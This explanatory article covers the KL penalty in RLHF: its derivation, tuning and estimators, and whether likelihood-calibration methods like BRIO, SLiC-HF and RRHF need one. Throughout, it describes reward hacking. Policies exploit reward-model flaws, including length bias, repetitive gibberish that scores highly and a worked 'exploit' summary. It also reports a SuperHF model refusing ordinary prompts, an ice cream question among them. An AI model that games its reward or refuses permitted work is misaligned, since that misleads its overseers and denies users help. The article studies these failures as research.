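# The KL penalty in RLHF, and whether likelihood-calibration methods need an equivalent

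## What are the KL penalty and likelihood calibration?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. It usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model close to the version it started from. Likelihood calibration is a simpler family of methods with much the same purpose. It directly raises the probability of better responses relative to worse ones, without reinforcement learning. Some of its developers argue that it doesn't need the KL penalty either. Whether they are right depends on what the penalty does and what else in a calibration method might have the same effect.

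### The RLHF pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy.

A language model that has only been pretrained on web text continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the base model Llama 3.1 405B, which completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 and then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the president's name and dates of office and stopped. RLHF is one part of that further training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement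 learning on problems with checkable answers.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the pipeline in a form that later work on calibration uses as its point of comparison. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned a pretrained model on posts paired with summaries by the posts' own authors, which gave them the supervised model (or SFT model, for supervised fine-tuning). Next they showed pairs of summaries to paid labellers, who picked the better one, and on these comparisons they trained a reward model: a copy of a supervised model with a new output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for post x and summary y. The loss for each comparison was

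−log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) )

where σ is the logistic function. Minimising it makes the difference between two scores an estimate of the log-odds that a person would choose the first summary over the second. In the last step the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes summaries of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that the reward model's scores go up.

The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and the judgements behind it are noisy: labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Lambert gives this gap between proxy and goal as the reason why the optimisation needs regularisation, meaning something that holds it back. Stiennon and colleagues put the restraint into the reward itself:

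R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model (a frozen copy of the supervised model), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for a summary that has become much more probable than it was at the start. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. The exact optimum of the penalised objective is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses.

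The last step used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and a value model estimates what score to expect. PPO raises the probability of a response's tokens if its score is above the estimate and lowers it if the score is below. To stop a single update from going too far, PPO takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside the range 1−ε to 1+ε. This clipping limits movement away from the most recent policy, and only the KL penalty discourages movement away from the supervised model. With ε at 0.2, clipping would still allow a token's probability to rise by 20% in each of twenty rounds, which would multiply it by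 38.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log[ P(y) / Q(y) ]

which is the average of the log-ratio over samples drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It isn't a true distance, because swapping P and Q changes the value. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, and that training has moved half of the policy's probability onto a response which the reference model almost never gives:

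| Response | Reference model | Policy | log(policy / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.67 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.91 |

Averaging over the policy's samples gives KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.30 × (−0.69) + 0.20 × (−0.67) + 0.50 × 3.91 = 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Averaging over the reference model's samples instead gives KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.60 × 0.69 + 0.39 × 0.67 + 0.01 × (−3.91) = 0.64 nats.

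The gap widens as C becomes less likely under the reference model. If the reference model gave C a probability of one in a million, with B making up the difference, the first figure would rise to 6.21 and the second would hardly move, to 0.69. The second average gives C almost no weight, so it reflects only the probability that A and B have lost. When a policy drops responses, the second figure is the larger one. A policy that always answers A is 0.51 nats from the original reference model in the first direction and infinitely far in the second, because it gives B and C probability zero.

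The RLHF penalty uses the first direction, KL(policy ‖ reference). It is impossible to sum over all possible responses, so engineers sample responses from the policy, compute their log-probabilities under both models and average the difference, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the book. This requires keeping the reference model in memory for the whole run.

Supervised training uses the other direction, with the training data in the place of the reference model. The derivation takes one line:

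KL(data ‖ policy) = E_data[ log P_data(y|x) ] − E_data[ log π(y|x) ]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second, including its minus sign, is the ordinary supervised loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. Minimising this loss therefore also minimises the KL divergence. Textbooks call this direction the forward KL and the direction used in RLHF the reverse KL. The difference matters because several calibration methods replace the KL penalty with a cross-entropy term. That term keeps the probability of the training text high, but it is averaged over that text, so it leaves out responses that only the policy has come to favour, such as response C in the table.

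### Where likelihood calibration came from

Likelihood calibration grew out of a fault in ordinary supervised training, which researchers noticed in translation and summarisation before anyone applied the method to human preferences. Maximum likelihood training raises the probability of one human-written target for each input. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *BRIO* that a model that fitted this objective perfectly would give every other output a probability of zero, and that the objective does not rank imperfect outputs against each other. They tested BART, a pretrained summarisation model, by comparing the best and worst summaries it had generated for each news article, as scored by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human summary. BART gave the better summary a higher probability 54.80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

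When a model ranks outputs badly, a more thorough search can produce worse text. Most systems of the time generated text by beam search, which builds an output token by token and keeps only the k most probable partial outputs at each step. A wider beam (a larger k) finds outputs with higher probability. But in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that widening the beam past a certain point made translations worse in almost all the language pairs they tried, mainly by making them shorter. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) named this pattern the beam search curse in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*.

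*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) then used an exact search to find the most probable translation under the model. For more than half of the sentences in an English–German test set, that translation was the empty string. Beam search had worked as well as it did partly because it failed to find the most probable translation.

BRIO addressed this by training on the ranking itself. Liu and colleagues had the model generate a set of candidate summaries, ordered them by ROUGE, and added a loss that stays positive until each better candidate's length-adjusted log-probability exceeds each worse one's by a set margin. On the test with the best and worst candidates, accuracy rose from 54.80% to 79.63%. Widening the beam from 4 to 100 now raised ROUGE-1 slightly, from 47.78 to 48.23, whereas it had lowered BART's score from 44.29 to 42.79. These results look better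 than they otherwise would because ROUGE was used both to order the training candidates and to score the test summaries. But ROUGE-1 still reached 47.53 when Liu and colleagues ordered the candidates by a different measure of similarity.

BRIO gives direct evidence on whether likelihood-calibration methods need an equivalent of the KL penalty. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the ranking loss alone, it could score summaries but could no longer write them, so they kept the cross-entropy loss alongside the ranking loss to preserve generation.

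*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) made the idea a separate stage after fine-tuning, called sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC. Its regularisation term could be either cross-entropy or KL. The following year, two groups replaced similarity to a human-written text with human preference. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses BRIO's ranking loss without its margin and adds cross-entropy on the highest-scoring response. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies SLiC to human preferences, with cross-entropy on a target text as the regularisation term. Both groups wanted something lighter than PPO, which in its standard form holds four models at once (policy, value model, reward model and reference model), whereas RRHF needs one or two. Much of the appeal of dropping the KL penalty is that the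 reference model is no longer needed.

Likelihood calibration requires only that a model give better whole responses higher probabilities. "Calibration" also has an older, separate meaning in machine learning, which is that a model's confidence in an answer matches how often the answer is right. Liu and colleagues note that a generator that spread its probability evenly over all tokens would be perfectly calibrated in the older sense but would write nonsense.

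### Offline and online sampling

PPO samples online: the responses it learns from come from the policy as it changes, so if the policy drifts somewhere strange, the next batch comes from there too. Calibration methods mostly sample offline, from a set of responses that somebody collected before training began. (Stiennon and colleagues also describe their work as offline, but they mean that human comparisons arrived in large batches. Their PPO step still sampled from the current policy.)

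Offline datasets differ in where their responses come from. In one version of SLiC-HF, the supervised model generates all of them, so the policy starts out training on text it would produce itself. In the direct version, the pairs come straight from the human feedback data. Other models wrote those summaries, and Zhao and colleagues warn that they may be quite unlike the supervised model's own output. RRHF can mix the model's samples with responses from other language models and people. A middle course between offline and online training is to train the policy, sample a new dataset from it, and train again. Liu and colleagues tried this with BRIO, and Yuan and colleagues with RRHF.

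A major argument for offline sampling is that it takes less computing time. When Yuan and colleagues ran RRHF on eight A100 processors, sampling a fixed set took 4 to 6 hours and training on it took another 4 to 6 hours. Training with online sampling took about 30 hours.

### What "needing a constraint" means

Yuan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for leaving out the KL term. They argue that it "degenerates" in RRHF because the samples are drawn before training, whereas PPO's come from a model that keeps changing. Even if this is right, the RRHF loss still contains cross-entropy on the best response, and training runs for only three epochs, on fixed samples, at a learning rate that peaks at 2 × 10⁻⁵. These can all help keep the model near its starting point without a KL penalty.

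A calibration method can restrain the model in three ways. It can include an explicit KL term, as one version of SLiC does. It can use a substitute, usually cross-entropy, which SLiC-HF describes as similar in effect to the KL term. Or it can rely on limits in the set-up that were not added to the loss as restraints, such as fixed samples, early stopping, a small learning rate or the margin δ. The calibration loss max(0, δ − log P(better) + log P(worse)) reaches zero once the better response leads by δ in log probability, and it then stops pushing that pair further apart. SLiC-HF used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for calibration, a hundredth of its rate for supervised fine-tuning. If a method works without an explicit KL term, that alone does not show whether it would work without the other two restraints.

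"Divergence" also has several meanings. Strictly, it means distance from the supervised model, which KL measures. People also use it to describe text that has degraded, as when RRHF with online sampling and no KL term began to produce friendly, empty replies that earned high reward. They also use it for training that doesn't stabilize. In the direct version of SLiC-HF, the calibration loss fell as it should, but the summaries kept getting longer.

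A policy can do well on one of closeness to the reference model, fluency and variety while doing badly on another. The policy that always answers A has a small KL divergence from its reference model in the direction that RLHF penalises, and its text is fluent, but it has lost all its variety. A policy can also move far from the reference model and write better as a result, since training is meant to change it somewhat. Most experiments on calibration measure only one of the three properties. Yuan and colleagues, for example, judged their models by reward, human comparison and perplexity, measured as how improbable the text is under a separate model, GPT-2. High perplexity is a reasonable sign of degenerate text, but none of these measures gives the distance from the starting model.

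## How does the KL penalty hold a model near its supervised start?

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to a network that wrote melodies in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They had trained the network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but its tunes wandered, and 63.3% of the notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. They wanted to correct this with rewards for following rules of music theory, without erasing what the network had learned from real songs.

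Earlier KL-control algorithms had measured an agent's drift from its own previous policy, or from a uniform distribution. Jaques and colleagues measured it from a frozen copy of the trained network, and RLHF inherited that choice. They maximised E[r]/c − KL(π ‖ π_ref), where c is a constant. Multiplying through by c gives the form in use today, with β in the place of c:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

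Repeated notes almost disappeared, and in a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred the new melodies to the original network's. A model that Jaques and colleagues trained on the music rules alone chose notes to which the original network gave a typical probability of 0.026, the same as random choice among the 38 possible actions would give.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the handwritten rules with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and the melody network with GPT-2. The penalty again guarded against collapse and unreliable scores, but it was also needed for the style tasks, where the model continued a passage from a book in a positive or descriptive tone. Labellers judged only the style, so the reward did not cover coherence or relevance, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to preserve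 these qualities from the reference model. Their reference was a pretrained model, with some extra training on books for the style tasks. Stiennon and colleagues later used the supervised model instead.

### A charge on every token

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio in the penalty splits into a sum over tokens:

log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ_t ( log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

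Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Each token therefore has its own penalty, β(log π − log π_ref). The reward model scores only complete responses, as Stiennon and colleagues note, so its score is applied at the last token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same arrangement in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* for InstructGPT, OpenAI's first models trained to follow instructions from the public. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the InstructGPT penalty as a safeguard against overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall.

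With β at 0.05, a token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the reward by 0.05 × log 4 = 0.07. A token whose probability has fallen increases the reward slightly. These increases can't outweigh the reductions on average, because the average penalty over the policy's own samples is β times a KL divergence, which is never negative.

The penalty combines two pressures, which become visible when the logarithm is split:

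−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β E[log π_ref(y|x)] + β H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The term with π_ref favours text that was probable at the start, and the entropy term favours variety. Jaques and colleagues also tried the π_ref term without the entropy term. The best policy is then deterministic, so it always picks the same note in the same context. Listeners rated the resulting melodies about as highly as those from the full penalty, but this was a weak test of removing the entropy term, since Jaques and colleagues restored some randomness when they generated the melodies.

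### The optimum in closed form

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt x, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log π*(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x)

Put this into the objective, and the two terms in log π_ref cancel:

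J(π) = E_π[ β log π* − β log π_ref + β log Z ] − β E_π[ log π − log π_ref ]
= β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Because Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. Lambert sets out this derivation for RLHF, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps. DPO, covered later, starts from the same formula.

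The KL divergence in the last line measures the distance to π*, not to π_ref. The penalty turns "get as much reward as possible" into "match this particular distribution", and the distribution is a reweighted copy of the reference model. Comparing two responses a and b shows how the reweighting works:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] × exp( (r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β )

β is thus an exchange rate between reward and improbability. If a was ten times rarer than b under the reference model, it needs a score higher by β log 10, or about 2.3β, to become equally probable.

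Suppose that a supervised model can write three summaries of a post. It writes an ordinary one with probability 0.70 and a good one with probability 0.29, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With probability 0.01 it writes a bad summary that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward model and scores 3. The optimum for several values of β is as follows:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean score | KL from reference (nats) |
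|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.035 | 0.961 | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.61 |

At β = 1 the policy mostly behaves as intended, and the good summary becomes the most common output. The exploit makes up more than half of outputs once β falls below about 0.54, and nearly all of them by β = 0.3. The mean score improves all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect this failure.

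The penalty protects better against exploits that were rare to begin with. If the supervised model had written the exploit once in a million times, its share at β = 0.3 would be 0.2% instead of 96%. Exploits that the reference model already often produces get through much more easily. Jaques and colleagues saw this when they used their method to generate drug-like molecules. The tuned model drifted towards simple, carbon-heavy strings, which scored well on most of the rewards and were also highly probable under the original network. The average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though drug-likeness was one of the rewards.

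A response with zero reference probability stays at zero however high its score, because exp(r/β) multiplies zero. Giving that response any probability would make the log-ratio infinite, and no finite reward could offset the penalty. Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the penalty is finite and a high enough reward can outweigh it. The penalty is the same for an excellent response as for an exploit with the same probabilities, so the table would not change if the third summary were excellent.

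### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In their example, β = 1 and the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and π* is the distribution of the original model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training a policy towards π* by minimising KL(π ‖ π*) is variational inference, in which statisticians approximate a posterior they can't compute directly with the nearest distribution they can represent.

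We can sample from the same posterior without training by drawing drafts from the reference model and keeping each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score. In the example with three summaries and β = 1, this keeps 5% of the ordinary drafts, 14% of the good ones and every exploit. About 8% of all drafts are kept, in the proportions 0.41 ordinary, 0.47 good and 0.12 exploits. A draft with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the posterior, because the filter can't keep a draft that the model never writes.

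Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why reward maximisation alone fails. When β is zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, even with a perfect reward model. They concede that a user may want only the single best summary or translation, but they argue that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor.

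They also argue, more boldly, that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it uses reinforcement learning. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning tends to degenerate without the penalty, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. If they are right, a calibration method could drop reinforcement learning without losing anything, provided that its objective still targets a distribution built from the reference model. The claim about degeneration now looks weaker, since some recent recipes for reasoning models work without the penalty.

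The Bayesian reading treats the reward model's scores as sound evidence, so a flawed score, as in the table, produces a flawed posterior. It also doesn't determine which β to use, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They also couldn't explain why, in 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The closed form gives the same relationship in the simple case where scores under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The optimum then raises the mean score by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). However, this relationship describes the optima for different values of β, and a training run need not pass through them.

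*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which discusses how to use language models safely as predictors, builds on the same idea. It treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way to condition a pretrained model, alongside prompting. But Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a model still behaves like a predictor after RLHF. The proof doesn't settle this, because it identifies the best policy rather than the one a neural network reaches after a limited number of updates.

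### Setting β in practice

Ziegler and colleagues noticed the gap between the optimum and the actual result when they compared training runs. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let β vary, using a controller:

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

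β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + K_β e_t), with K_β = 0.1

When the policy's KL from the reference model is above the target, β grows and pulls the policy back, and when the KL is below the target, β shrinks. In one experiment the target was 8 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. A measured KL of 8.8 nats would raise β by 1%. Clipping caps each change at 2%, so β needs about 35 updates to double.

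Most later work went back to a constant coefficient. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for InstructGPT and got the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at 0 and 2. *REBEL* (2024), which compares several training algorithms, used 0.05 for PPO on the Reddit summarisation task from Stiennon and colleagues. Lambert gives the same figure for open-instruct, a current open-source training library.

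These numbers are hard to interpret without the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's samples. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted theirs, so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average. Under their training loss, though, a difference of 1 between two scores means that a person would prefer the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time. At β = 0.05, π* multiplies the supervised model's odds between two such summaries by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Spread over a summary of 40 tokens, this is a factor of only 1.65 per token, but the optimum at ordinary values of β is still far from the supervised model.

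A policy that stays close to its start at such a β may not have reached the optimum. The PPO runs in *REBEL* made a single pass over the prompts at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. RLHF therefore also uses the small learning rates and short training that may restrain calibration methods, so an RLHF model's closeness to its start shouldn't be attributed to the penalty alone. This is one reason engineers log the KL divergence itself during training. Lambert says a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

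The penalty also measures drift only on the prompts used for training. Ouyang and colleagues found that, despite the KL penalty, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. These updates use a cross-entropy term, the same general kind of term that some calibration methods use in place of the KL penalty.

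### Estimating the divergence, and where to put it

In 2020 John Schulman, who led the work on PPO, described three ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled responses. Write w for π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), with y drawn from the policy:

k1 = −log w
k2 = (log w)²/2
k3 = w − 1 − log w

For the three summaries, with the policy at its optimum for β = 1, they give these values:

| Response | k1 | k2 | k3 |
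|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Good | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Exploit | 2.48 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Average over the policy | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The true divergence is 0.30 nats. The plain log-ratio, k1, has the correct average but is noisy, and a single sample can be negative. The estimator k3 has the same average, is never negative, and varies about half as much in this example. The average of k2 is too high.

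It would be natural to conclude that k3 is the best choice, and for monitoring a run it often is. Training needs the gradient of the divergence, however, meaning the direction in which to change the policy's parameters, and a good estimate of a quantity can have the wrong gradient. The correct one is

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log(π/π_ref) ∇log π ]

Reinforcement learning multiplies each response's reward by ∇log π. Subtracting β k1 from the reward, as Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang did, therefore produces exactly this gradient. The alternative is to add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly, and then the three estimators behave quite differently. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, tabulate the results for samples from the current policy:

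| Estimator in the loss | Average gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | No restraint on average |
| k2 | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) | The intended penalty |
| k3 | ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) | A penalty in the other direction |

The expected gradient of k1 is zero because its derivative is ∇log π, which averages to zero under the policy since the probabilities sum to one. An engineer who differentiates k1 directly as a loss will therefore see an accurate KL curve while the penalty only adds noise to the gradient.

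The result for k3 matters more, because GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, puts k3 in the loss. Zhang and Ba credit Tang and Munos, among others, with pointing out in 2025 that this penalises the forward KL. The two directions of KL push down a newly favoured response with different strength. In the example at β = 1, the correct gradient pushes down the exploit's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) with a strength of 0.26, compared with 0.11 for the gradient of k3. The push from k3 can never exceed the response's current probability, so it is weak while an exploit is still rare, when a penalty could stop it most easily. Zhang and Ba repair k3 by multiplying it by a factor that always equals one but has a nonzero gradient.

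Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss usually also changes which tokens' penalties affect each token's update. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO updates each token's probability using that token's penalty and those of all later tokens, since an early word can lead the rest of the response somewhere unusual. When it is in the loss, the update uses only the token's own penalty. Including the later penalties gives the exact gradient of J, but Zhang and Ba found that this didn't help with long chains of reasoning, and they recommend using only each token's own penalty. They tested tasks with reliable rewards, such as mathematics problems, so their advice may not apply to a learned reward model, which is less reliable and makes the penalty more important.

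### Why clipping does not do the same job

PPO's clipping and a KL penalty measured from the latest policy both limit the size of each update, but not the total distance from the supervised start. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested such a penalty as an alternative to clipping, doubling or halving its coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target.

Suppose that in every round of training the KL penalty applies to the latest policy π_t instead of π_ref, and that each round reaches its optimum. Then π_{t+1} is proportional to π_t exp(r/β), and after n rounds

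π_n(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( n r(x, y)/β )

This is the optimum of a single round with the coefficient β/n. Each round changes the model only modestly, but n rounds weaken the penalty by a factor of n. At β = 3, the exploit in the earlier table has a probability of 0.02 after one round, 0.12 after three, and 0.96 after ten. If the penalty were tied to the original reference model, the probability would stay at 0.02 however long training continued.

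He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that standard PPO is too strict because it keeps each update close to both the starting model and the latest policy. As the latest policy moves away from the starting model, fewer policies satisfy both conditions, and some good ones are excluded. They replaced the single penalty with a weighted pair, giving weight α to the KL from the starting model and 1 − α to the KL from the latest policy. In a helpfulness test judged by another language model, the new version won 58.5% of comparisons against standard PPO.

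Their objective is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two models, and the blend moves as training proceeds. If every round reached its optimum, the process would settle at π_ref exp(r/(αβ)), up to normalisation, which is the same policy an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient αβ would produce. In that idealised case, the method improves training by making the same optimum easier to reach. As α, the weight on the starting model, approaches zero, that optimum moves steadily further from the starting model, and at zero the policy maximises the reward alone.

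## What happens in RLHF when the penalty is weak or absent?

With β at zero, nothing in the training objective preserves qualities that the reward doesn't measure. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue book passages in a positive tone. In one version of the task, the reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which scored each text by its log-odds of being positive. Without a penalty, the policy continued every excerpt printed in the paper with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of a positive review.

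They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus. The output became more varied but was still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly"), and it scored about as well. This suggests that the other part of the penalty, which favours text with high probability under the reference model, kept the output readable.

This is an extreme case, because the classifier had learned only to tell good reviews from bad ones. Reward models trained on human comparisons of whole responses cover more of what people want, and policies that exploit them fail in less obvious ways.

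### Human ratings and unstable runs

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a series of summarisation policies at different values of β, with an early version of their reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the labellers' preferences and the model's predictions were anti-correlated. One policy had a KL of 250 from the supervised model. For a 48-token summary, that is more than 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 180 times as probable as it was under the supervised model.

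One error a policy could exploit was the reward model's bias towards longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate for people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

Ouyang and colleagues got poor human ratings for InstructGPT with β at zero, even though training still included the extra updates on pretraining text. In that experiment, a cross-entropy term on ordinary text did not make up for the missing KL penalty. The result may not carry over to calibration methods, because they usually apply cross-entropy to good responses to the training prompts, which is a more direct restraint.

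Overoptimisation isn't the only way for an unpenalised run to fail. *SuperHF* (2023) compares RLHF runs that differ only in the coefficient, and scores the last 400 completions of each with a test reward model:

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.21 | −2.13 |

The runs with a small KL coefficient got *less* reward, which *SuperHF* attributes to unstable training. But all the other settings came from the best RLHF run, so they may have suited a penalised policy better than an unpenalised one.

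SuperHF, an alternative to RLHF that uses repeated supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, can also collapse without a penalty. A model trained with a KL coefficient of zero was asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, and it replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards. It gave this answer or a close variant to almost every prompt designed to provoke harmful output, and to some ordinary ones. The text is fluent, so a measure of fluency such as perplexity would probably not detect the problem.

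### Measuring overoptimisation with a "gold" reward model

Human labels are too expensive for tracing the whole curve of quality against distance, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3-style policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the policies were not directly trained on.

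They compared two ways of optimising. One was PPO, with the KL penalty set to zero in all but one set of experiments. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training of the policy, and its KL divergence from the supervised model has a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

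With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold score of the supervised model to zero. These curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the original) have different values for the two methods. Roughly, a measures how quickly optimisation improves the gold score at first, and b measures how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the results well. They found the formula for reinforcement learning by trying several, and it probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

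Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The decline is slower under reinforcement learning, but past d = exp(a/b) the policy is worse than the supervised model, even though the proxy score has kept rising.

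Larger proxy models had a smaller b, and more training data also raised the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL of 10 nats can reflect much more optimisation under one method than under another. Some policy changes add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly affect both. Comparisons between RLHF and calibration methods therefore can't assume that equal KL distances mean equal exposure to the reward model's errors.

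### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in a set of runs where the policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. They found that, whatever the coefficient, the gold score followed the same curve against KL divergence from the initial policy as it did without a penalty. Penalised runs settled at an earlier point on that curve, which they describe as similar to early stopping.

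At a given KL, penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but the same gold scores. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues left it out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

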